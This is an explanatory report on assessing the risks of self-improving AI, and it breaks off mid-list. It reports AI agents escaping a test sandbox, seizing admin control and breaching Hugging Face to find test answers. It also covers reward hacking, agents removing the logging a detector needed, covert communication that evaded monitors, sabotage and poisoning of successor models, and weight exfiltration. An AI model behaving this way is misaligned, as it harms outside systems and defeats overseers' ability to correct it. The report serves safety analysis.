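# Risk assessment and safety protocols for self-improving AI systems

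## Self-improving AI and what a risk assessment does

A self-improving AI system changes its own memory, code, weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) or training process, or does much of the work of building its successor, to perform better. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This remained a thought experiment for half a century. Conitzer (2026) reports in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI companies are now starting to pursue it, and that a single general request from an ordinary user was enough to make a commercial AI train a small language model from scratch, though the model was not very good.

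Assessing a system's risk means determining what harm it could do, how likely that harm is, and whether that risk is tolerable. The usual methods were developed for products that stay the same after testing. A self-improving system is difficult to assess mainly because it changes after it is tested.

### What changes when a system improves itself

Researchers use "self-improvement" for everything from a chatbot rereading its draft to a program rewriting its own source code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the field's vocabulary (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) obscures these differences. It is better to distinguish the methods by what remains changed after they have run. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) sorts self-improvement by the component that changes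 and rates the typical risk of each kind. Most of the examples below are agents, which are language models that use tools and read the results in a loop until they finish a task. An agent's harness is the instructions, code and stored notes around the model.

| What changes | Example | Typical risk |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | Self-Refine: a model criticises its own draft and rewrites it | Low |
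| Stored memory | Reflexion: an agent notes the lesson of a failed attempt and reads it before the next one | Low to moderate |
| Tools and skills | Voyager: an agent saves programs that worked in a library and calls them in later tasks | Moderate |
| Instructions | ELITE: an agent edits its own harness and keeps the edits that help | Moderate to high |
| Weights | Self-Rewriting: a model edits its own weights directly | High |
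| The improvement procedure | MetaSkill-Evolve: a fast loop writes skills, and a slower loop changes how the fast one writes them | High to very high |

Refining an answer doesn't change the model, so the improvement doesn't carry over to the next task. Refinement may not even improve the answer. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models without outside feedback largely failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made a good answer worse. The other kinds of change last, from a new memory entry to a retrained model. Each of these lasting changes is an update, and the chain of versions descended from one starting system is its lineage.

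Updates can greatly improve an AI system's performance without changing its underlying model. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a review in the Chinese technology press, ELITE raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, from 60.0% to 85.6% this way. Assessing only the model would not have revealed this gain. Direct edits to weights are at an earlier stage. In the Self-Rewriting experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems and improved for eight rounds in a row. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7% to 70%. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse.

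### When improvement becomes recursive

The improvement procedure is the process that proposes, tests and accepts updates. If the procedure can itself be changed, improvement can become recursive, with each improved system better at producing the next improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is self-modification, which need not improve the system, as when a virus scrambles its own code. Weak recursive self-improvement is a search for gains within a fixed method, and those gains taper off. Strong recursive self-improvement improves the method itself, and according to the paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached this level.

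Showing that a method has improved requires a controlled comparison. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes one in which the old and new methods receive the same starting system, experience and budget, and their results are compared. The paper reserves its highest level for systems for which an independent evaluator has established such a gain. Heavier use of AI in a laboratory does not meet that standard by itself.

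Recursive self-improvement can also happen without a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through a whole organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. At the large developers, this loop takes the form of AI research automation, in which AI does the research and engineering that produces better AI. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), where the term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" in the term could be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word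 only to describe the structure of the process, which feeds back into itself.

A self-modifying agent is still one program after it changes itself, and a careful engineer can list its parts and compare the two versions. When a company uses one model to help develop another, the models are separate, and developing the second takes many people months of work. That leaves more time to object, but nobody can read the difference between two large models line by line.

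### One turn of the cycle

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of improvement as generating candidate changes, selecting one and committing it. In symbols, this is S(t+1) = F(S(t), Δ*), where F applies the selected change Δ* to the system at round t to produce the system at round t+1. The formula doesn't guarantee that the new system is better or safer than the old one.

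The self-improvement cycle can be divided into five steps: propose, build, test, accept and reuse. Suppose a coding agent keeps failing on tasks that involve dates. It proposes an edit to its own instructions, builds the edited version and tests both versions on the same tasks. If the new version scores higher, the procedure accepts it. The edited version then takes the next job and drafts the next edit, so a mistake that the test missed affects later work and edits.

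At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, people still do several of these steps. They choose the problem and decide what would count as success. Claude does most of the building and designs a growing share of the experiments. For testing, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed code change, and human engineers also review code. People decide which results to trust and which models to release. Customers divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

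Chen and colleagues distinguish a human in the loop, who reviews each change, from a human on the loop, who audits outcomes and controls deployment while an automatic signal does the scoring. Nearly all the work in their survey has a human on the loop. Fully closed loops are rare, and the most consequential are those where a system also rewrites its own definition of "better".

### How far this has gone at Anthropic

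*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic's research institute published in June 2026, is the fullest public account of the company-sized loop. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says that figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, and Anthropic suspects the true increase was somewhat lower.

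Other figures measure what Claude can do unaided. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as graded by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The company also tests each new model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the figures do not carry over to real training runs, though they are a sounder basis for comparing models.

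One research problem in AI safety is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers working on this problem closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible outcomes in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

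People still have an advantage in choosing what to work on, and there is only limited evidence that it is eroding. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong direction and asked what Claude would have done instead. A Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. By September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The acceleration factor, which is the present rate of AI progress divided by the rate expected without AI help, would summarize the speed-up in a single number. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first outside attempt to measure such a speed-up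 with access to internal data.

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls because returns diminish or because chips and electricity run short, though today's abilities still spread through the economy. The company thinks this is unlikely. In the second, efficiency gains compound while people continue to set directions and judge results. Anthropic believes this is where things are heading and expects the slowest remaining human step to set the pace, as code review already does in places. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their successors, the supply of computing power determines the speed, and people's role narrows to oversight and verification. Anthropic's concern in this third future is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend and would reject. Misalignment is rare today, but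 it could compound as models build models. For an assessor, the futures differ most in who decides whether to accept the AI's work.

### The ordinary steps of a risk assessment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the structure that the main international standards share: plan, identify, analyse, evaluate and mitigate, with monitoring and review throughout. The standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm, the relevant sense here.

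A town has an old steel footbridge. The council first decides what the bridge is for and how much risk it will accept, say a yearly chance of collapse below one in a million. An engineer identifies what could go wrong: rust at the joints, a lorry hitting a pier, or a crowd on the night of the summer fair. The engineer then estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and finds that rust is slow and lorries are rare, but that three hundred people on the deck would push the chance of collapse far above the limit. So the council braces the deck and allows no more than a hundred people on it at a time, and the engineer confirms that the remaining risk is below the limit. After that, someone inspects the joints every year.

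AI developers have their own terms for the parts of a risk assessment. A threat model is a specific account of how a system could come to cause serious harm, like the engineer's story about the fair. A capability threshold is a level of ability or effect, set in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards. It partly serves the same purpose as the council's limit, but it measures what a system can do, not how likely harm is. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds to the risk that others' systems already pose. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report is a developer's published account of the risks of its current models and its reasons for continuing.

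Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI-specific risk standards address narrow systems and predate today's general-purpose models. These standards fit general-purpose models poorly, even those that don't improve themselves.

### Three assumptions that self-improvement breaks

The town's engineer relies on a few unstated facts: the bridge will be the same tomorrow, it did not build the engineer's instruments, and it rusts slowly.

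An AI system stays as it was when assessed only if it retains nothing it learns in use. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and applies it again in later work; a model trained on that work may then inherit the habit. The two agents would have looked identical in a test on the first day. Yang rates changes to skills as a moderate risk and changes to weights as a high one, but here a change to skills can lead to a change to weights, so rating each component separately understates the danger. Even ordinary training changes what a model can do. When testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that snapshots from different points in training had different strengths, and based its capability assessment on the highest score that any of them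 achieved. That works for a handful of snapshots, but it is harder to see how it would work for a system that keeps producing new versions indefinitely.

AI evaluations are already only partly independent of the systems they test. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the technical document that accompanies its release), Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. A misaligned model could in principle have tampered with its own test. Anthropic judged the risk insignificant because its training methods seldom produce dangerous aims and because it had found no evidence of them in this model. The second reason is weaker than it looks, since some of the evidence behind it may have come from the software the model helped debug. The problem can also arise without scheming, through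 reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Chen and colleagues observe that systems which grade their own training tend to drift into it.

Self-improvement can also leave too little time for review. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on that release, puts the interval between Anthropic's models at a month or two and criticizes the fact that outside testers get only days. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, shortens the interval further, because the model can start work on its successor before outsiders have seen it. People may keep the formal right to approve each step but lose the ability to use it. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees only that an opaque program has marked the defendant "high-risk", and who will seldom overrule it. Small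 agents leave even less time for review. AIDE², a system in Huxiu's review, ran unattended for eight days and found seven improvements to itself. At that pace, the results of a week-long outside test would be about six changes out of date.

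## When to assess: before training, internal use and release

Developers usually do their main safety assessment shortly before release, because that is when outsiders get to use the model. This is too late for a self-improving system, and some systems are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it appeared to be more powerful than the company's top model, Mythos, and that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The data included training data for AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). An assessment that waited for Model 2's release would never take place, and meanwhile the model would be helping to make its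 successors.

A model used inside the company can also have access to things that a customer's copy doesn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, attributes the near-term danger of sabotage mainly to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, since these could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was using it in research, model training, security and safeguards, according to company documents quoted in a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*.

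### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of serious harm before release happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Without being told to, agents running on those models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models and datasets. They were searching for the answers to the test.

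OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Internal Model 1. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial model running with reduced safeguards for the test. Internal Model 1, which drove most of the intrusion, was a research model of similar scale. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI explains that it had trained Internal Model 1 for traits including persistence and collaboration between agents, that only a small number of staff used it, and that it was never meant for the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model.

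The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. Notes like this grew into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time an OpenAI team saw both the message board and the internet access, but the leaders who later ran the security response did not see the significance of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

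On 4 July the agents' activity disabled an internal service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had regained internet access, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production machines. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its agents until 20 July, nearly eight weeks after its staff first noticed a problem.

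The test that led to the intrusion was a safety measure. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that its customers' versions have. Nobody had yet assessed how the models would behave in that setting. Examining the release version more closely would not have helped much, because that version is safer than the one tested. OpenAI later repeated the test and found that adding the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

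#### What training had taught the model

OpenAI then searched the records of earlier training for the same behaviour and found that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar conduct more likely later. Over one training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, agents went out of bounds to probe their surroundings more and more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

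Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made this worse. They made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up. Many had already got the correct answer by cheating, but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's own grader did not check this, so the extra attacks gained them nothing.

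This account of the training rests almost entirely on OpenAI's own review, so outsiders can check the intrusion much better than its cause. OpenAI did commission two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis. But it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and that window leaves out May and June, when the behaviour took hold. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic and that its technical report, unlike METR's, reproduces almost none of the models' reasoning.

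#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the default had been to let the activity continue. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and it is expanding the graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

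OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company already knew what the agents had done when it improved the monitors used in its investigation.

### Four decision points

A developer has four natural points at which to stop and assess a model. At each point, the developer knows more about the model than it did before but can undo less of what has already happened.

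| Decision | What the developer can know | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | The planned tasks and rewards, the isolation and monitoring, and forecasts from earlier models | Everything, since the model does not exist yet |
| First internal use | Test results from snapshots, and the record of behaviour in training | Nearly everything, if few people use the model and its work stays separate |
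| Wide internal use | How the model behaved in real work during a limited trial | Access to the model, but not easily the effects of its code, data and research |
| Release | Full test results, outside testers' findings and the record of internal use | Access to a hosted model, but not harm already done or published weights |

Before training starts, reviewers can assess the plan, though there is no model to test yet. OpenAI intended its research model to be persistent and to collaborate, and it showed both traits in the incident. A reviewer could have asked what such a model would do with a task that had no solution. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company uses Claude Mythos to check training tasks for any that would reward seeking power or resources. Mowshowitz doubts that this check works when a task is impossible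 or missing a piece. OpenAI's agents were working on such tasks when they first tried to get around their restrictions.

A forecast can also trigger safeguards this early. In an answer printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI wrote that any model it expects to reach "Critical", the top capability level in its framework, needs additional safeguards during development, even if the company never deploys it externally. The timing is right, but the rule applies only to the most capable models. It could easily miss a case like the one in May, which started as cheating on routine tasks.

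One review at the start of training is not enough, because training may last months and a model with tools is already acting in the world during that time. A safety framework hosted by METR (2025) schedules lighter checks and full evaluations at set trigger points throughout development. For the OpenAI model, a late May check that considered the message board and the internet access together would have come six weeks before the intrusion.

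A small trial makes sense at first internal use, but having few users is not enough to make a trial small. What the model can access, including during testing, is a better measure. Few people at OpenAI used Internal Model 1, but its agents still had a wide reach because the tests ran on infrastructure shared with other work.

Once a model is in wide internal use, withdrawing it means finding everything that still runs it or derives from it. On 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. Two days later the company stopped training and running models derived from Internal Model 1. On 29 July it shut down one more snapshot of the same family, which the first shutdown had missed. On 19 July, before any of these shutdowns, agents running a different internal model had used access that the earlier agents left behind. This was a model with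 few users, and one that had spent months writing code and training data for a whole company would leave far more to trace. Some of that material would already be in the next model's weights.

Small agents that rewrite their own code pass the same four points in days: someone switches the loop on, the agent begins working with its first accepted update, other agents or teams adopt its skills, and customers get the agent. A committee that met weekly could not have kept up with AIDE². People can realistically review such a system's starting conditions, and its updates when they spread to others. Automatic tests have to cover the updates in between.

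### Anthropic's timetable for internal models

Under version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significantly greater risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. It always includes any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The risk of helping someone make chemical or biological weapons does not bring an internal model into scope, but it can require a separate analysis when a model is released publicly.

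If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model's risks of these two kinds significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days. The next regular report must also cover any decision to use such a model internally that no report has yet reviewed, and discuss how the company made the decision and whether it still appears reasonable.

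The word "determines" weakens the rule, because the 30 days run from the determination rather than from the model's first use, and the timing rules set no date by which Anthropic must decide. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* raised this problem under version 3.0, which had the same feature. Anthropic published its risk analysis of Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. That was late if Anthropic made its determination on the first day, but within the rule if it made it after 8 March or never judged the model to be in scope. The post did not establish which had happened, and argued that the determination should come before internal use. It quoted Anthropic's admission that it "was not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first deployed Mythos internally, which supports this argument.

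Without a determination, a model could be in internal use for about seven months before a regular report covered it. This could happen if its use began the day after a coverage date, the report for that date appeared a month later, and the next report came six months after that. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves relevant development and deployment decisions, so someone inside the company may well have reviewed the model by then, but outsiders would have no assessment to read.

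IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a simpler trigger. Whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should write a risk report arguing that the model is safe to deploy. Developers would still have to judge what counts as "substantially", but they can date the deployment from their own records.

### The review of Model 2

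Anthropic has gone beyond its timetable in at least one respect, by reviewing Model 2 before general internal use. Mowshowitz describes the procedure from the August risk report, in which Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company began with a limited deployment in parts of the organisation with better controls. The review was much shorter than one before release and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. Anthropic says the review was short out of practical necessity.

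The main weakness of assessment at this stage is that most or all of the evidence comes from earlier checkpoints (snapshots saved during training), because the final version has only just been produced. Checkpoints can differ in ability, as those of Claude Opus 4.6 did. More worryingly, if behaviour worsens during training, tests on earlier checkpoints tend to make the final model look safer than it is. In the OpenAI case, serious unauthorised communication rose sharply over the course of training, so a test on an early checkpoint would have found less of it than the finished model had.

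Model 2 was also harder to judge than its predecessors. It scored 62.8% on a test of diagnosing problems that had come up in Anthropic's own research, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic reported less confidence than before in its assessment of automated research, because its most concrete tests no longer detect gains in ability.

The limited trial partly makes up for this. It allows time to rerun the most important tests on the final version, and it produces evidence about how the model behaves in real work, which no checkpoint can provide. The trial has these benefits only if wide use waits for the results. Mowshowitz argues that the main review should come before widespread internal deployment, because that may be the greatest danger, and accepts that this would be expensive.

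### What the delay costs

When releases are a month or two apart, a one-week review before wide internal use takes up between an eighth and a quarter of the interval. Staff continue their research with the previous model during that week, but a company that reviews every strong internal model this way will still notice the delay, and its competitors may not be doing the same. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company alone, but a much weaker one against a week's review of a model that no customer is waiting for.

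Acting late can disrupt more work than stopping a test early. Stopping the test on 27 June would have delayed one evaluation while staff investigated. Two months later, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company described the cost and the research delays as significant. It had also rebuilt part of its research infrastructure, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. The incident does not explain all of the cost and disruption, since OpenAI was also responding to the abilities of its next model, Astra.

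The comparison makes early action look better than it is, because it picks out the one alert that turned out to matter. Staff who stop a run for every alert will mostly stop harmless runs, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for its 30-minute rule. According to Mowshowitz, a second stage of filtering at Anthropic cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real alerts.

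An early assessment can also miss the problem. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and has since added tests for it, including a security exercise that can't be solved without breaking the rules. A week's delay therefore improves safety only if the tests run during that week can detect such problems. The case for the delay is strongest before wide internal use, when a model is about to start work on its successor and a missed fault would be hardest to undo.

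## Identifying how self-improvement could cause harm

Reviewers mostly find the problems they look for, so before choosing tests, an assessor writes a threat model for each harm that self-improvement could cause. The threat model traces the harm from its first cause to the damage. For example, a model might put a flaw in its successor's training data, the tests might miss it, and the company might then give the successor more access. This sequence shows where someone could look for the problem or intervene, whereas "the model becomes misaligned" is too vague to test.

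### Harm without any defect

Progress can become too fast even if every model works as intended. New versions come out faster than people can review them, while hospitals and banks repair their software no faster than before. Eventually a dangerous ability arrives before anyone has built a safeguard against it. Reviewers may let the process continue anyway because, as Conitzer warns, the AI argues that it is safe.

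In its August risk report, Anthropic considered an extreme version of this, in which automated research multiplies the effective scale of AI development by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year. Anthropic links loss of control to models that develop dangerous goals. Mowshowitz, who quotes the report's figures, objects that rapid automation could end in disaster even if nothing in particular goes wrong.

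Slower fields offer some protection. One person Anthropic interviewed estimated that AI speeds up robotics research by 10%, and drug trials still take years. But slow drug trials don't delay attacks on software, so these bottlenecks protect some parts of society much better than others.

Self-improvement could also suddenly concentrate power, even if the model works as intended. A company or government with a lead in AI could use its AI to extend that lead, then turn it into an advantage in weapons, surveillance or technology that nobody else can counter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) warns that rapid research under human control could upset the balance of power within and between nations. A perfectly obedient model would make this worse because it would never refuse an instruction.

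Testing the model's behaviour reveals little about this risk. An assessor has to ask who may use the strongest internal model, for what purposes, and who outside the company knows it exists. The case for this chain of events relies on argument because no laboratory experiment could reproduce it.

### Defects that pass from one version to the next

A misaligned model that helps build its successor could influence it by altering the training data, weakening the code, or writing grading rules that reward the wrong behavior. If the successor picks up the unwanted aim and people trust it with more than they trusted the earlier model, the harm could come several versions after the cause.

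Experiments support some of these links. Gong and colleagues cite work on "subliminal learning", in which one model passed a trait to another through generated data that showed no visible sign of the trait. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of covert sabotage during the training of a successor. Some attacks succeeded without lowering performance on the assigned task. Monitors that could read the agent's reasoning caught more attacks, but not all. Neither result shows how often a model would start such a chain on its own.

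Safety can also decline through a series of updates that each look harmless. Suppose a coding agent breaks a permission rule in 2% of test tasks, and each update raises that rate by half a percentage point, so that it reaches 12% after twenty updates. On a test of 300 tasks, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 0.8 points, so comparing one version with the next would not reliably reveal the rise.

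Updates that look safe individually may cause harm in combination. Pu and colleagues describe an attack called EvoBreak, which combined stored experiences that each looked benign and got harmful responses from the agent in later sessions. Correcting the problem can also make an agent less useful. In another experiment, giving a web agent memories of past refusals reduced its unsafe actions but made it refuse more legitimate requests.

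An error in the test signal is more serious in a self-improvement cycle than in a single test. The improvement procedure keeps whatever scores well, so each round selects changes that benefit from the error, and the next round builds on them. Pu and colleagues report one experiment in which agents wrote their own tests and the results stayed favourable while performance on a protected outside test got worse. In another, researchers removed the fixed reference points from a system whose evaluator and skills evolved together, and one of its measures then passed almost everything.

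Repeated small errors can also erase rare cases. *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift* (2026), an engineering blog post, shows this with a simulation that estimates a bell curve from 60 samples, draws the next 60 from the estimate, and repeats. Each round loses one sixtieth of the variance on average, so about half remains after 40 rounds ((59/60)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.51). The extremes disappear first. A model trained repeatedly on its own output can lose rare cases in a similar way, and some of those may be the situations where safety matters most. Mixing in real data slows the loss.

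The last way self-improvement could cause harm is by making the safety evidence unreliable, since models such as Claude Opus 4.6 already help to produce it. A model could tamper with this work, or miss a problem because it shares a blind spot with its successor. The safety report would then show no problems, and the company would widen access because of it. Pu and colleagues cite a case involving the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. One version removed the logging that a hidden detector needed, without correcting the behaviour it was meant to fix. This kind of failure is worse than a bad update alone, because people also lose the means of finding out that the update was bad.

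### The Evolutionary Safety taxonomy

In September 2026 Gong and colleagues proposed the term "evolutionary safety" for the study of how safety properties survive, weaken or recover as systems build on their own improvements. They describe six forms the risk can take, which can overlap, and one update can produce several of them.

| Manifestation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent drift | Priorities move away from the intended aims | A research agent comes to prefer publishable findings to replication |
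| Error accumulation and amplification | Later updates build on an earlier mistake | An inaccurate summary becomes the basis of a reusable skill |
| Experience contamination | False or hostile information enters stored material | An agent remembers a permission that nobody gave |
| Safety-property erosion | A constraint weakens while performance improves | A retrained model refuses harmful requests less reliably |
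| Evaluator drift and selection distortion | The standard of judgement changes, or a fixed one is biased | An evaluator learns from outputs that it previously approved |
| Risk inheritance and propagation | An unsafe tendency reaches descendants or other systems | A successor learns a shortcut from its parent's work |

The taxonomy also divides a self-improving system into five domains where such changes can arise or persist:

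- the agent's stored state, such as its memories, skills, tools and workflows;
- the model's weights;
- evaluation and feedback, including the tasks from which the system learns;
- the hardware and basic software on which it runs;
- the improvement procedure, together with the ways in which several systems adapt to one another.

An assessment focused on the model could easily miss the last two. For example, an automated repair to a chip design can pass its functional tests while weakening access control, and later designs may reuse the faulty part. Gong and colleagues also cite an experiment in which repeated feedback on their tasks led agents to develop covert ways of communicating. The agents leaked confidential information despite explicit rules and monitoring of their messages, and their weights never changed.

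An assessor can pair each of the six manifestations with each of the five domains to get thirty questions, such as whether errors could accumulate in stored skills or whether a hardware change could weaken a safety property. Some questions will be irrelevant to a given system, but the grid makes it harder to forget a whole area. The grid covers only changes in a system's safety properties, so excessive speed and the concentration of power need to be assessed separately.

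The taxonomy comes with a warning that faults can be traced to the wrong cause. If five versions share a fault, the first may have passed it to the rest, or the same biased evaluator may have produced it five times. Deleting the first version's faulty skill would help only if the later versions inherited the fault. A fault that testers find after an update may also have been present from the start, so the timing doesn't prove that the update caused it.

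### What experiments have and have not established

An October 2026 survey by Pu and colleagues lists four failures that experiments have already produced: systems lose old abilities as they gain new ones, their safety behaviour weakens, versions that perform worse pass tests the systems wrote themselves, and contamination persists in later versions.

The clearest example of inherited contamination involves Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own editing procedure. Researchers gave it a poisoned set of test tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the editing agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks. The instruction persisted through further rounds on clean tasks, but disappeared in a run whose tests explicitly penalised the vulnerability.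 Removing the poisoned tasks was therefore not enough, and the fix that worked required someone to know what to penalise.

Even this experiment doesn't show what happens when the improvement procedure itself becomes unsafe. The researchers varied the tasks, not the procedure, and the change they documented was to the second agent's instructions. Pu and colleagues conclude that evidence "remains limited" for systems that revise their own improvement procedures and then reuse them.

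*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 114 studies, of which 26 used the label "recursive self-improvement" and claimed to have produced a better improver. Only four of the 26 (15%) compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget, and at least one of those four found mixed results. Another seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, which can show that allowing changes helps but not that the later improver is better.

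Those figures are about ability, and there is even less evidence about safety. Pu and colleagues examined six systems that reuse a revised improvement procedure and found more direct evidence about performance than about whether safety constraints and human intervention kept working over time.

Some reported gains may come from extra computing rather than a better procedure for self-improvement, which would make runaway progress less likely. But an unsafe change to that procedure could do unusually wide damage. A bad skill affects the tasks that use it, while a change that lets skills bypass security checks can affect many later updates. Few researchers have run the experiments that would reveal such failures, so assessors should not treat the shortage of reported failures as evidence of safety.

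### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic uses a narrower list for catastrophic misalignment. Its February and August reports both describe eight pathways, which the forum post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) groups into four pairs:

- interfering with safety research, either by holding back effort broadly or by undermining particular projects;
- helping future misaligned models, through hidden weaknesses in code or poisoned training data;
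- escaping control, by copying its own weights to outside computers or by running undetected inside the company;
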